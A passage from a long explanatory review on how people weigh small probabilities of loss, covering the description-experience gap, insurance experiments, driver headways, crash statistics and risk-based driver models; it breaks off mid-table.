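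Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but not the only one. People typically drew 20 times in all before choosing, and in 36 per cent of cases they missed at least one possible outcome. Some experimenters reduced or removed the mismatch between what people saw and the true odds, for example by making people draw 100 times. The average gap in those experiments was still 14.8 points, with results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. Wulff and colleagues also picked out 3,681 choices in which people happened to see frequencies within a tenth of the true ones, and a gap remained. Because the experiments used different problems and methods, we cannot use these figures to calculate what percentage of the gap was due to small samples.

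One result of the meta-analysis favours risk-neutral models. People who read the odds typically chose the option with the better average 55 per cent of the time. People who sampled chose the option with the better average in their own sample 66 per cent of the time if they had seen every possible outcome, and 89 per cent of the time if they had missed one. This is partly because small samples exaggerate the difference between options, which makes the choice easier. When the samples closely matched the true odds, the advantage shrank to 69 per cent against 63. A model that averages costs can therefore predict the choices of people who learn from samples fairly well, provided it averages over the outcomes they have seen. If it uses the true odds, it will predict more caution than most of them show.

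### Choices that hide overweighting

A person can overweight the frequency they have seen and still act as if they underweight the true probability. Suppose the true chance of a loss is 10 per cent, but someone sees it only once in 50 draws. On prospect theory's 1992 loss curve, a 2 per cent chance has a weight of about 6 per cent, which is three times the frequency this person saw but still less than the true chance. Someone who never sees the loss may give it no weight, whatever the shape of their curve. An experimenter who compares the choices with the true odds will conclude that both people underweight rare losses.

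Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, separated the two effects in an experiment with 198 people in Nottingham. Each gamble was a deck of cards in two colours, one for each prize, and participants chose repeatedly between the gamble and various guaranteed sums. One group read the percentage of each colour. Three groups turned over all 40 cards in the deck, so the frequencies they saw matched the true odds exactly. A fifth group saw only 18 cards, too few for the frequencies to match the true odds exactly.

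Measured by simple choices, the experiment reproduced the usual gap between people who sampled outcomes and people who read the odds. Those who sampled chose as if they overweighted rare outcomes 9.35 percentage points less often. When the experimenters tested each possible cause separately, only seeing the rare outcome too rarely had a significant effect.

Cubitt and colleagues then fitted a probability weighting function to each group. People who had seen the whole deck or read the odds generally overweighted rare outcomes. Among people whose 18 cards contained too few of the rare colour, the overweighting seemed to vanish, because the biased sample offset it.

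Sampling error did not explain all of the underweighting. One of the groups that saw all 40 cards still gave the smallest chances of a prize less weight than people who had read the odds. This group had no on-screen record of the cards, so its members may have remembered them badly, or been cautious because they did not trust their memory. The experiment is also a limited guide to crashes, because nobody could lose money, a rare bad outcome meant failing to win a prize, and no probability was below 2.5 per cent.

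Other experiments do not settle whether people still overweight rare outcomes after experience. Among the curve-fitting analyses that Wulff and colleagues collected, 14 found overweighting and 12 underweighting. The methods differed widely, and two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same data.

Even a perfectly representative sample gives less information than a stated probability. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, give the example of a manager who can earn a certain $2 million or launch a product that pays $12 million or nothing. The launch is better on average if its chance of success is above 16.7 per cent. A manager who knows that the chance is 20 per cent therefore knows that the launch is better on average. A manager who has seen one success in five launches has observed the same rate, but if every success rate seemed equally likely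 beforehand, there is still a 26 per cent chance that the true rate is below 16.7 per cent and the certain sum is better.

To measure how much this doubt matters, Klingebiel and Zhu added a group of people who read a record of a sample instead of drawing it themselves. This group gave small probabilities less weight than people who read exact odds, but more than people who drew the samples themselves. Part of the gap between those two groups therefore comes from having a sample instead of exact odds, and part comes from drawing the sample oneself.

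Missing information cannot explain the full-feedback results, because participants see what both buttons pay in every round. Hertwig and Erev report that rare outcomes still had too little influence after 100 rounds. People also do not seem to misjudge how often rare outcomes occurred, since their estimates in the sampling design were about right or slightly too high.

People may give rare disasters too little weight because they recall only a few past outcomes when they choose. In a competition to predict the choices people make from experience, the leading models assumed that a person recalls about five past outcomes of each option and tends to pick the option that did better in that small sample. If a loss happens 1 per cent of the time, five outcomes recalled at random will include no loss 95 per cent of the time, however many outcomes the person has experienced.

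*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes how people's response to a rare event changes over time, a pattern that Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev reported in 2015. In the first few rounds after the event, people behave as if it had become less likely to happen again. Their sensitivity to it then rises, peaks about 12 to 15 rounds after the event, and fades. If drivers react the same way, they may not be most careful on the first trip after a scare on the road.

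### Insurance against unlikely losses

People do not always overweight rare losses, even when they are told the odds. Paul Slovic and colleagues, in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), asked people to imagine drawing a ball from an urn. In one urn, 1 ball in 1,000 meant losing 1,000 points, and in another, 250 balls in 1,000 meant losing 4 points. The average loss was 1 point for every urn, and so was the insurance premium. People bought more insurance against the likely small losses than against the unlikely large ones, the opposite of what prospect theory's weighting curve suggests.

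Slovic and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that each further point lost hurts less than the one before, so losing 1,000 points feels less than 250 times as bad as losing 4. The other is that people do not protect themselves against a loss whose probability falls below some threshold.

Later experiments cast doubt on the finding. Theil (2000), in *To Insure or not to Insure?*, gave 118 students in Vienna similar imaginary risks, but stated the losses in money and the probabilities as the average number of losses per thousand. Insurance again cost exactly the average loss, which was 100 for every risk.

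| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | Share who preferred insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 59.8% |
| 0.5% | 20,000 | 59.0% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 57.3% |
| 5% | 2,000 | 41.9% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 25% | 400 | 28.2% |

Theil concluded that the 1977 result was an artefact of the unusual way the experimenters presented the problem. His evidence that the urns and points mattered comes from comparing experiments on different people in different countries, so it is weaker than a test that varies one feature at a time. But an experiment with real money found a preference in the same direction. Participants first earned $60 by answering quiz questions and could then lose some or all of it. When the average loss and the insurer's mark-up stayed the same, they bought more insurance against the less likely, larger losses.

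The results of Jaspersen and colleagues in the previous section point the other way, since their participants insured a larger share of a loss when it was more likely. But in that experiment, the possible loss did not grow as its probability fell. Together, the experiments do not support a general rule that people who know the probability of a loss neglect it simply because it is unlikely.

### People who pay nothing and people who pay too much

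Averages can hide a split between people who ignore a risk and people who dread it. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) let people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss. At most probabilities, the average bid was close to the average loss. At the lowest probability, 1 per cent, the bids formed two clusters, one at zero and the other far above the average loss of 4 cents.

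A second experiment raised the loss to $40, which made the average loss 40 cents a round. The split appeared again and lasted through 50 rounds. That is still little experience of such a rare event, because a loss with a 1 per cent chance each round has a 61 per cent chance of never happening in 50 rounds.

In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) found the same split when the stakes were large and the chance of a loss was very small. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When people did not know the exact probability of a loss, fewer refused to pay anything, and the rest offered more. Worry about the loss affected what people would pay much more than their estimates of its probability did.

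Because of this split, a single model fitted to a whole population can mislead. Suppose half of a group would pay nothing to avoid an average loss of 40 cents, and the other half would pay 80 cents. The group would pay 40 cents on average, as a risk-neutral model predicts, but no one in it would pay that amount. A model in which everyone overweights the loss would fit half the people better and the other half worse.

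### Disaster insurance outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, many people don't insure against floods and earthquakes, even when the premium is below the average loss. Mark Browne and colleagues (2015) compared flood insurance with bicycle-theft insurance at a German insurer. After allowing for the difference in average losses, they found that customers preferred to insure against theft, which is more common and less serious.

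These choices conflict with a simple extension of prospect theory. Under the theory's 1992 formulas, a person would pay about 2.6 times the average loss to remove a 1 per cent chance of a loss, and about 20 times the average loss to remove a one-in-a-million chance. *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2009) shows that the standard weighting functions imply people will insure fully against any loss that is unlikely enough, even if the insurance is overpriced. According to al-Nowaihi and Dhami, the functions account for people overweighting low probabilities but not for people ignoring extremely low ones.

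People can neglect a disaster without underweighting its probability. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, propose that people would insure sensibly if they knew the odds of a rare event, but that finding out the odds takes time and effort. If the risk is probably tiny, the search may not seem worth the trouble, and people who skip it don't buy insurance. Low sales of flood insurance may therefore mean only that customers never looked into the risk.

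People may give rare disasters more weight if they are told the chance of a loss over many years instead of one, an approach that Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) discuss in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*. A flood with a 1 per cent chance each year, for example, has a 26 per cent chance of happening at least once in 30 years. Hearing the larger figure could persuade more people to buy flood insurance, but Chaudhry and colleagues call it an open question whether the effect lasts.

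### What drivers learn from trips without a crash

Drivers learn about crashes from sources that can push them in opposite directions. Warning signs and accident statistics resemble stated odds, and people tend to overweight small stated odds, at least down to about 1 per cent. Uneventful trips resemble a sample in which the rare loss never appears. According to Hertwig and Erev, people who have both a description and their own experience give rare outcomes less weight than people who have only the description. A driver who knows the accident statistics may therefore still act largely on a record of uneventful trips.

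A risk-neutral model that uses the true odds can then predict either too much caution or too little. In the opening example, it predicts that a driver for whom a crash is as bad as 3,000,000 lost seconds will hang back. But if that driver has never crashed and judges the odds by that record alone, following closely seems to lose only 10 seconds, while hanging back loses 30, so the driver follows closely.

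The model makes the opposite error for a driver who has had one crash in 20,000 trips. At the original crash cost of 1,000,000 seconds, it predicts that this driver follows closely. But the driver, going by personal experience, puts the chance of a crash at 1 in 20,000 and the average cost at 60 seconds, and so keeps farther back. Both drivers are risk-neutral, and the model mispredicts them only because it uses odds that neither has experienced.

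A crash-free record is also weak evidence of safety. By Klingebiel and Zhu's method, someone who starts with no idea of the risk and completes 500 trips without a crash should still see a 61 per cent chance that the risk is above 1 in 1,000 per trip. Drivers who recognise this may remain cautious, especially if they respond to ambiguous odds as people did in the large-stakes insurance experiment.

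Near misses are more common than crashes, and drivers can interpret them in two ways. If they happened on 1 trip in 1,000, about 86 per cent of drivers would have at least one in 2,000 trips. A driver who sees a near miss as a crash that almost happened will probably think crashes more likely afterwards. Another may see it as proof that quick reactions prevent crashes, and become more confident. A modeller who knows only the true crash rate therefore cannot tell whether drivers give it too much or too little weight.

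## How do drivers on real roads trade time against the chance of a crash?

Traffic recordings show how much margin drivers keep, whatever they believe about the odds of a crash. One common measure is time headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the driver's own speed. At 70 miles an hour, a two-second headway is a gap of about 63 metres.

### Headways, gaps and speeds

National Highways, which runs England's motorways, advises drivers to keep a headway, or time gap to the car ahead, of at least two seconds on a dry road and four on a wet one. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV traces the two-second rule to reaction times, which range from under one second to about two. If two cars at the same speed brake equally hard, the one behind stops in time as long as its driver's reaction time is shorter than the headway. A driver with a one-second headway therefore usually avoids a crash,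 and hits the car ahead only if it brakes sharply while the driver is slow to react.

Many drivers follow the car ahead with a time gap, or headway, of less than two seconds. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) reports an average headway of 1.42 seconds for drivers following another car on a highway. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2019) fitted a curve to headways from 1,341 car-following episodes in American traffic recordings. The curve has a median of about 1.5 seconds, with 73 per cent of headways under two seconds and 17 per cent under one. These figures leave out drivers with an open road ahead, so the share of all drivers under two seconds is lower.

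*Single-vehicle data of highway traffic* (1999) found that almost one driver in four kept a headway of less than a second. Drivers did so more often when traffic flowed freely, so congestion does not explain the shortest headways. *Highway traffic data* (2019) compared German motorway recordings with two minimum headways and found that 56 per cent of vehicles fell below the longer one at least once and 31 per cent below the shorter. But some short headways are not the driver's choice, because a driver can fall below the minimum for a few seconds when another car cuts in.

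Headways also vary too much for one number to describe them. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) describes their distribution as a bell curve with a long tail of larger gaps, and interprets this as a mixture of following closely out of habit and being deliberately cautious.

Drivers who turn across traffic choose a different margin, the time until the next vehicle arrives. Traffic engineers summarise these choices with the critical gap, the shortest gap that a typical driver will accept. The *Highway Capacity Manual*, a standard American reference, puts it at 4.1 seconds for a left turn off a two-lane main road and 7.1 seconds for a left turn onto that road from a side road. Much of the difference arises because the turn from the side road takes longer, so the longer gap does not mean that drivers are more cautious there.

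Drivers judge gaps in oncoming traffic by distance as well as time. In the simulator study *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2022), Arkady Zgonnikov and colleagues found that drivers were more willing to turn left in front of an oncoming car when it was farther away, even if it would arrive just as soon. The more distant car must be going faster to arrive at the same time, so hitting it would be worse.

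Driving faster is the most direct way to save time. In Britain in 2023, about 45 per cent of cars in free-flowing traffic broke the speed limit on motorways, as did about 44 per cent on 30 mph roads but only about 10 per cent on rural single carriageways with a 60 mph limit, according to the Department for Transport. In the United States, 29 per cent of road deaths in 2024 were in crashes involving speeding, according to *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) by NHTSA, the federal road safety agency.

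### How often do drivers crash?

American police recorded 6.18 million crashes in 2024 over 3.29 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.9 per million miles. Those crashes involved 10.9 million vehicles, so an average driver is in a recorded crash about every 300,000 miles, or once in 25 years at 12,000 miles a year. Many minor crashes are never reported to the police. The National Safety Council includes them in its estimate of 13.1 million crashes, about twice the police figure.

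Deaths are much rarer. NHTSA (2026) estimates that 1.10 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2025, or one death every 91 million miles. The rate fell to 0.99 in the first quarter of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026).

The risk a driver adds by following closely is harder to measure. Tailgating is a factor in about one in eight crashes on England's motorways and major A roads, according to National Highways figures published by the London Road Safety Council. If an eighth of all driving were tailgating, it would be no more common in crashes than on the road in general. To calculate the added risk, a researcher would need to know how much driving happens at each headway and how else drivers who follow closely differ from the rest.

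### Pricing a faster trip

Economists compare deaths with lost time by using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay to reduce a small risk of death, scaled up to one death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. That is the current official American value, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates each year.

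The U.S. Department of Transportation values an hour of travel time at $21.80 per person in *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026). By its figures, one death is as bad as losing about 650,000 hours, or 2.3 billion seconds.

A driver alone in a car takes an hour to travel 60 miles at 60 miles an hour. At 66, the trip takes five and a half minutes less, a saving worth $1.98. At the average death rate for 2025, the slower trip has a 0.66 in a million chance of killing someone. If fatal crashes rise with the fourth power of speed, a rule of thumb from the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson, driving 10 per cent faster raises that risk by 46 per cent, because 1.1⁴ is about 1.46. The added risk of about 0.31 in a million costs $4.35 at the official value, more than twice what the saved time is worth.

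This result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Cost of the added risk | Value of the time saved |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $4.35 | $1.98 |
| Risk rises with the square of speed | $1.97 | $1.98 |
| Road with half the average death rate | $2.17 | $1.98 |
| The same safer road, with time at $28.20 an hour | $2.17 | $2.56 |

The last row uses the federal value for personal travel between cities, which the California transport department, Caltrans, lists beside the local one. All four rows leave out injuries, damage and fuel, which would count against the faster trip. They also include every death in the driver's cost, although 38 per cent of the people who died in 2024 were pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or others outside an enclosed vehicle. The cost would be smaller for a driver who cared only about people in cars.

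A driver who takes the faster trip may therefore be careless, selfish or badly informed, or may be on a safer road. The official value is also not a neutral standard for judging whether drivers overweight small risks. It comes largely from studies of how much extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs, and those workers may overweight small chances of dying. If so, the $14.2 million already includes the overweighting, and a driver whose choices match it could be overweighting small risks just as the workers do.

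The calculation is more informative for close following, where the result is lopsided. A driver who drops back from 1.4 seconds behind the car ahead to 2 seconds arrives 0.6 seconds later, however long the trip, provided nobody moves into the gap. At official prices, that delay costs about a third of a cent, so staying close is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1 in 3.9 billion chance of a death, about 0.1 per cent of the average risk on a 20-mile trip. Few safety researchers would expect the added risk to be that small.

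Drivers who follow closely may be giving crashes far too little weight. They may also want something other than time, such as keeping other cars out of the gap or making the driver ahead move over. Or they may not be making a trade at all, since Jeremy Phillips, head of road safety at National Highways, says most people who tailgate do so unintentionally.

In 1987 the United States let states raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles an hour. Orley Ashenfelter and Michael Greenstone, in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), estimated that in the states that did so, speeds rose by about 4 per cent and death rates by about 35 per cent. Travellers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death, roughly a fifth of the 650,000 hours that today's official values would require for each death. But legislators rather than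 drivers chose the higher limit, and they may not have expected so many deaths.

### What are drivers trying to control?

Researchers can also learn how drivers treat risk by watching what they do when a road becomes safer. A risk-neutral driver should give up some of the added safety to save time. Suppose a driver picks the speed v that minimises the cost of each mile,

a/v + kv⁴,

where a is the value of an hour and k is how dangerous the road is. The first term is the cost of time and the second the cost of crashes. The total is lowest when v⁵ = a/(4k). If engineers halve k, the driver goes 15 per cent faster, and the risk per mile falls by only 13 per cent instead of 50. Drivers who use up most of a safety improvement are therefore not necessarily irrational.

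Gerald Wilde's risk homeostasis theory, which he set out in 1982, predicts that drivers will fully offset any safety improvement by taking more risk. In this theory, people compare the risk they perceive with a target level that depends on what they gain from taking risks and from being careful. If the road becomes safer, they drive faster or pay less attention until the perceived risk returns to the target. The theory therefore predicts that the crash toll will fall permanently only if the target falls.

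Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala proposed in the 1970s that drivers usually feel no risk. Haste and habit lead them to drive faster or closer until a safety margin becomes too small. They then feel risk and back off.

Ray Fuller proposed that drivers control how difficult the task feels. They slow down when driving takes almost all of their ability and speed up when it takes much less. Fuller later called this risk allostasis, meaning that drivers keep their feeling of risk within a preferred range. That range shifts with their goals, so a driver who is late will accept a stronger feeling of risk.

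Martin Schmidt-Daffy's prospect-balancing theory (2014) is the closest to prospect theory. In it, a driver weighs going slower against going faster, but distorts the values and probabilities of arriving on time and of avoiding an accident. According to Schmidt-Daffy, these distortions usually favour caution.

| Theory | Predicted response to a safer road |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral choice | Drivers speed up but keep part of the added safety |
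| Risk homeostasis | Drivers change their behaviour until the added safety is gone |
| Näätänen and Summala's threshold | Drivers speed up if they can do so without their margins feeling too small |
| Risk allostasis | Drivers speed up if the road feels easier to drive |
| Prospect balancing | Drivers speed up if a crash seems less likely, but remain more cautious than the odds warrant |

Drivers do respond to some safety measures. In a trial in Munich, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and observers noted that drivers with the brakes took corners more sharply and kept to their lane less accurately. Terje Assum and colleagues found in *Risk Compensation: The Case of Road Lighting* (1999) that Norwegian drivers went faster and concentrated less after the authorities lit a road. Both results fit every theory in the table, because drivers can feel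 better brakes and see better lighting.

A fixed target level of risk is harder to reconcile with the long-term record. The American road death rate fell from 3.35 per 100 million miles in 1975 to 1.19 in 2024, according to NHTSA. People drove much more in 2024, but deaths per head still fell, from about 21 to about 12 per 100,000 people. A defender of risk homeostasis can reply that the target fell as people grew richer and had more to lose. But unless someone measures the target separately, the same reply could be made about almost any trend.

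Experiments on felt risk give some support to both Fuller and the threshold theory. In 2008, Fuller and colleagues showed people videos of the same roads at different speeds. Ratings of difficulty and felt risk rose together as speed increased, but people estimated the chance of a crash as near zero until the speed was high. In *That's Close Enough* (2010), Ben Lewis-Evans and colleagues had 40 people follow a car in a simulator at headways from 0.5 to 4 seconds. Their risk ratings were low or zero at long headways and began to rise when the headway shortened to about two seconds.

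That threshold is longer than the headways many drivers keep. If it applies on real motorways, these drivers feel some risk and follow closely anyway, which conflicts with the idea that drivers back off as soon as they feel any. But the experiment took place at 50 kilometres an hour, so the threshold may differ at motorway speeds.

Schmidt-Daffy's simulator experiment is the most direct evidence that drivers can be more cautious than a risk-neutral model predicts. In it, 24 men earned money for arriving quickly and lost money if they hit a deer. They drove more slowly than the speed that would have earned them the most. Because the stakes were money, the experiment didn't have to put a price on death. But collisions had to be common enough to study, so the result is weak evidence about how drivers treat crashes that happen once in 300,000 miles.

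### Models that replace the average

Some modellers describe drivers without assuming that they calculate an expected loss from the true odds of a crash. One approach is the risk field, a map of how dangerous each position around the car feels to the driver. Jensen, Luster and colleagues, in *Mathematical Models of Human Drivers Using Artificial Risk Fields*, describe how Sarvesh Kolekar and colleagues built one by recording how drivers in a simulator reacted to obstacles at various positions in front of them. In a later model, Kolekar and colleagues multiplied the field by how bad it would be to hit whatever lay inside it. The product resembles an expected loss, but the field comes from drivers' reactions instead of crash frequencies. The modelled driver also keeps the product below a threshold rather than trying to minimise it.

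Jensen and colleagues instead attached the field to the road. Their modelled driver looks a fixed time ahead and prefers actions that lead to low-risk positions without hard steering or braking. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(−risk − effort), the same form as in the noisily rational model. But the driver considers only one future for each action, so the model has no outcome probabilities to weight correctly or incorrectly.

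Researchers fitted the model to six students who drove a 4.8-kilometre course at night, using only their weaker hand, and steered around four tyres. The model predicted a car's position 20 seconds ahead to within a few metres. It was worse at predicting when drivers would speed up or slow down, which is an important weakness in a model of how people trade time against risk. The course also had no other traffic.

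Evidence-accumulation models, also called drift diffusion models, describe how a driver chooses under time pressure. A running total of evidence starts between two boundaries, one for braking and one for steering. It drifts towards one of them as the driver takes in the scene, while random noise pushes it back and forth. The driver acts when the total reaches a boundary, so the model predicts both the choice and how long it takes, but it has no term for how bad a collision would be.

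In *Understanding driver cognition and decision-making behaviors in high-risk scenarios*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) put 58 drivers through three emergencies in a simulator and modelled their responses in this way. The drift rate depended on the driver's initial speed and the distances to other vehicles.

| Emergency | Drivers who mainly braked | Drivers who mainly steered | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
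| Another car cuts in | 54 | 4 | 2 |
| The lead car brakes hard | 9 | 49 | 18 |
| A car swerves and reveals an obstacle | 12 | 46 | 12 |

The model's predicted response times followed the same trends as the recorded ones. But Huang and colleagues had calibrated about a dozen parameters to those same responses, so the fit does not show how well the model would predict responses in a new emergency.

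Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) ran that kind of test in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Their simulated driver imagines many paths that another car might take, and assumes the car will probably obey the rules of the road until it visibly breaks them. Surprise builds as events depart from what the driver expects and prefers. When it passes a threshold, the driver compares a limited number of new plans and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy, a score that in this model averages over the imagined paths instead of using the true odds.

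Schumann and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two emergencies, then kept them fixed for a third. In the first, a car ahead brakes suddenly. The model's braking times increased with the initial gap, much as a meta-analysis had found for real drivers.

In the second, an oncoming car drifts into the driver's lane. Human drivers usually escaped when the car crossed at a steep angle or entered only part of the lane, but most of the 21 or 22 drivers in the intermediate case crashed. The model did the same, crashing in 82 per cent of intermediate runs. When Schumann and colleagues had it compare ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52 per cent. However, when the oncoming car entered only part of the lane, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

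The data for the third emergency came from 52 Canadian drivers, who had the right of way when another car turned into their lane. Schumann and colleagues report that the model closely reproduced the main effects in this experiment too, without new parameters.

In the intermediate case, the model crashed less when it could compare more plans, even though the weight it gave to collisions had not changed. Some real drivers may also crash because they run out of time to find a way out. A modeller who treats every emergency response as a considered choice could wrongly conclude that these drivers care little about crashing. Earlier choices, such as headway and speed, are better evidence of how much risk people accept.

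### Felt risk and calculated risk

If drivers respond to felt danger, modellers need to know how that feeling relates to the movement of the cars. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, showed 2,164 people videos of an automated car in 105 motorway events, such as a car merging and then braking hard. Participants rated the most dangerous moment of each short clip, giving 141,628 ratings.

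He and colleagues used these ratings to estimate how felt risk rose and fell during each event. They checked the method against continuous risk ratings from 25 people in a simulator. Across nine events not used for calibration, the estimates differed from the continuous ratings by about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, and the average rank correlation was 0.72.

Clips with the same peak rating could differ in how long the danger seemed to last. The cues that predicted felt risk also changed during an event. Signs of conflict with the other vehicle became more important as felt risk rose, and signs of how steadily the vehicles were moving became more important as it fell. A formula with fixed weights for distance and closing speed would miss this change.

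In most events, felt risk also rose quickly and faded more slowly. This pattern is partly an assumption of the method, which builds each estimate from curves with this shape, although He and colleagues based the curves on the continuous ratings from the simulator. A crash risk calculated only from the cars' current positions and speeds can drop as soon as the cars move apart, while a passenger may still feel uneasy.

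These ratings cannot show whether people overweight crashes, because a score of 6 out of 10 does not correspond to any specific probability. The participants were also passengers watching a screen, so they were in no danger and could not save time by accepting more risk.

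## Can a larger collision cost repair a risk-neutral model?

Raising the collision cost, which means assuming that the driver minds crashes more, lets a risk-neutral model explain any single example of cautious driving. Whether the same collision cost still explains the driver's behaviour when the risk changes depends on how people weigh probabilities.

### Where the two explanations agree and disagree

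Suppose a person faces a loss L with probability p, and gives that probability a weight of w(p). To avoid the risk, they will accept any certain cost up to w(p)L. A risk-neutral model with a collision cost of C predicts that they will accept any certain cost up to pC. The two limits are the same when

C = w(p)L ÷ p.

For simplicity, this leaves out prospect theory's value function, so a cost twice as large counts as exactly twice as bad.

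If a person faces a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000, the 1992 loss curve gives that probability a weight of 3.97 per cent, so the person will give up as much as 39.7 to avoid the risk. A risk-neutral model with a collision cost of about 3,970 predicts the same limit. The same choices therefore fit someone who overweights the probability about fourfold and someone who weights it accurately but counts the loss as 3,970.

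The model's predictions stop matching the cost that the person feels when the probability changes. The table compares the two with the collision cost held at 3,970. The last column gives the collision cost that would make them match at each probability.

| Chance of the loss | Cost the person feels | Risk-neutral prediction | Collision cost that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 170 | 397 | 1,700 |
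| 1% | 39.7 | 39.7 | 3,970 |
| 0.1% | 8.4 | 4.0 | 8,400 |
| 0.01% | 1.7 | 0.4 | 17,300 |

The model overestimates people's caution when the chance of a loss is moderate and underestimates it when the chance is very small. It predicts that a person will take a detour that costs 250 to remove a 10 per cent chance of the loss, but they won't. It also predicts that they won't take a precaution that costs 1 to remove a 0.01 per cent chance, but they will. Raising the collision cost corrects the second error but makes the first one worse.

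How much this matters depends on the range of risks in the data. At low probabilities, the collision cost that fits roughly doubles each time the probability falls by a factor of ten. If the risks in a data set differ only by a factor of two, a single collision cost is off by about a quarter, which a modeller may never notice. The error grows to a factor of ten when the risks differ by a factor of 1,000. A modeller who chose 17,300 because it fitted routine driving at a 0.01 per cent risk would predict a felt cost of 1,730 at a 10 per cent risk, where the person's felt cost is only 170. The repaired model would therefore predict far too much caution in the most dangerous scenes.

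All of this assumes that drivers weigh crashes by the 1992 curve. If they underweight rare crashes, as people who learn from samples often seem to, the errors may be in the opposite direction.

### What data would tell them apart?

To test whether a person gives small probabilities extra weight, a researcher would need that person's choices about the same crash at several known probabilities. If the fitted collision cost rises steadily as the probability falls, either the person is giving small probabilities extra weight or something else is producing the same pattern.

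A curved cost function can imitate it rather well. Suppose someone takes the odds at face value, but a loss of x feels as bad as x raised to the power 1.45, so that large losses hurt disproportionately. This person would give up 1.7 to avoid a 0.01 per cent chance of losing 1,000, and 42 to avoid a 1 per cent chance. Both figures are close to those in the table. The only sizeable difference is at 10 per cent, where this person would give up 204 instead of 170. Barseghyan and colleagues could separate the two effects in insurance because households chose from menus of several deductibles. A study of drivers would need something similar, such as choices that make a crash milder as well as choices that make it less likely.

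Ordinary driving rarely provides such choices. A driver who speeds up makes a crash both more likely and more severe, so the probability and the loss change together. The researcher also has to estimate the chance of a crash from a traffic model, and the driver's own estimate may be different.

### A car-following model with a crash weight

Hamdar, Mahmassani and Treiber (2014), in *From Behavioral Psychology to Acceleration Modeling*, put a large collision cost into a working traffic model. Their simulated driver follows another car and gives each possible acceleration a the utility

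U(a) = G(a) − w_c × p_c(a),

where G(a) is the value of gaining or losing speed, p_c(a) is the driver's estimate of the chance of hitting the car ahead, and w_c is the crash weight. The driver then picks an acceleration by the noisily rational formula. Most car-following models include rules that make collisions impossible, but this one has no such rule, so its drivers avoid crashes only because of the penalty.

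The function G comes from prospect theory. It treats speeding up as a gain and slowing down as a loss, and initially gives losses four times the weight of gains. But the formula applies no weighting function to the crash probability, so the model is risk-neutral for crashes, and w_c is its collision cost.

To estimate the chance of a crash, the driver looks τ seconds ahead and assumes both cars will carry on as they are. The driver is unsure of the other car's speed, and the typical error is a fraction α of that speed. Hamdar and colleagues started with τ = 5 seconds and α = 0.08. At 20 metres a second, the typical error is then 1.6 metres a second, which adds up to 8 metres over 5 seconds.

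These assumptions determine the gap the driver keeps in steady traffic. Let T be the time headway, not counting a minimum gap of 3 metres. If both cars travel at speed v, the driver has vT metres to spare, and a crash happens within τ seconds only if the driver has overestimated the other car's speed by more than vT/τ, which is T/(ατ) times the typical error. The errors follow a bell curve, whose height at z typical errors from the centre is proportional to exp(−z²/2).

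The driver settles at the headway where accelerating slightly would add as much to the crash penalty as it adds to the value of the speed gained. The added penalty is proportional to w_c × exp(−z²/2), with z = T/(ατ). At the balance point, this product equals a number that depends on the speed and the other parameters but is tiny compared with w_c. Setting that number to 1 and solving for T gives the approximation

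T ≈ ατ√(2 ln w_c),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The crash weight is inside a logarithm and then a square root, so even enormous changes in it barely alter the headway. The last column of the table uses the full formula, which includes the speed and the other parameters.

| Crash weight | Approximate headway | Headway by the full formula at 20 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.72 seconds | 1.58 seconds |
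| 100,000 | 1.92 seconds | 1.80 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 2.10 seconds | 1.99 seconds |

A driver who treats every crash as ten times as likely as it is behaves exactly like one whose crash weight is ten times as large. In this model, the tenfold increase lengthens the driver's headway by only about 0.2 seconds. Headways vary much more than that for other reasons, so a researcher could hardly detect the overweighting from headways alone.

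The driver's uncertainty about speed, α, has a much larger effect, because the headway is proportional to it. The approximate formula gives a headway of 1.42 seconds, the average in one of the highway studies, for a crash weight of about 550 if α is 0.08, and for a crash weight of 100,000 if α is 0.059. So a driver who minds a crash about 180 times as much, but is somewhat surer of the other car's speed, keeps the same gap.

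### Fitting the crash weight to traffic

Hamdar and colleagues fitted the model to videos of cars on Interstate 80 near San Francisco, recorded on an April afternoon in 2005. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates sets of parameter values and keeps the ones that fit best. The search began with ten sets of values close to the starting values, and stopped when the error fell below 15 per cent or no longer improved. The average fitted values for two 15-minute periods were as follows.

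| Parameter | Starting value | First period | Second period |
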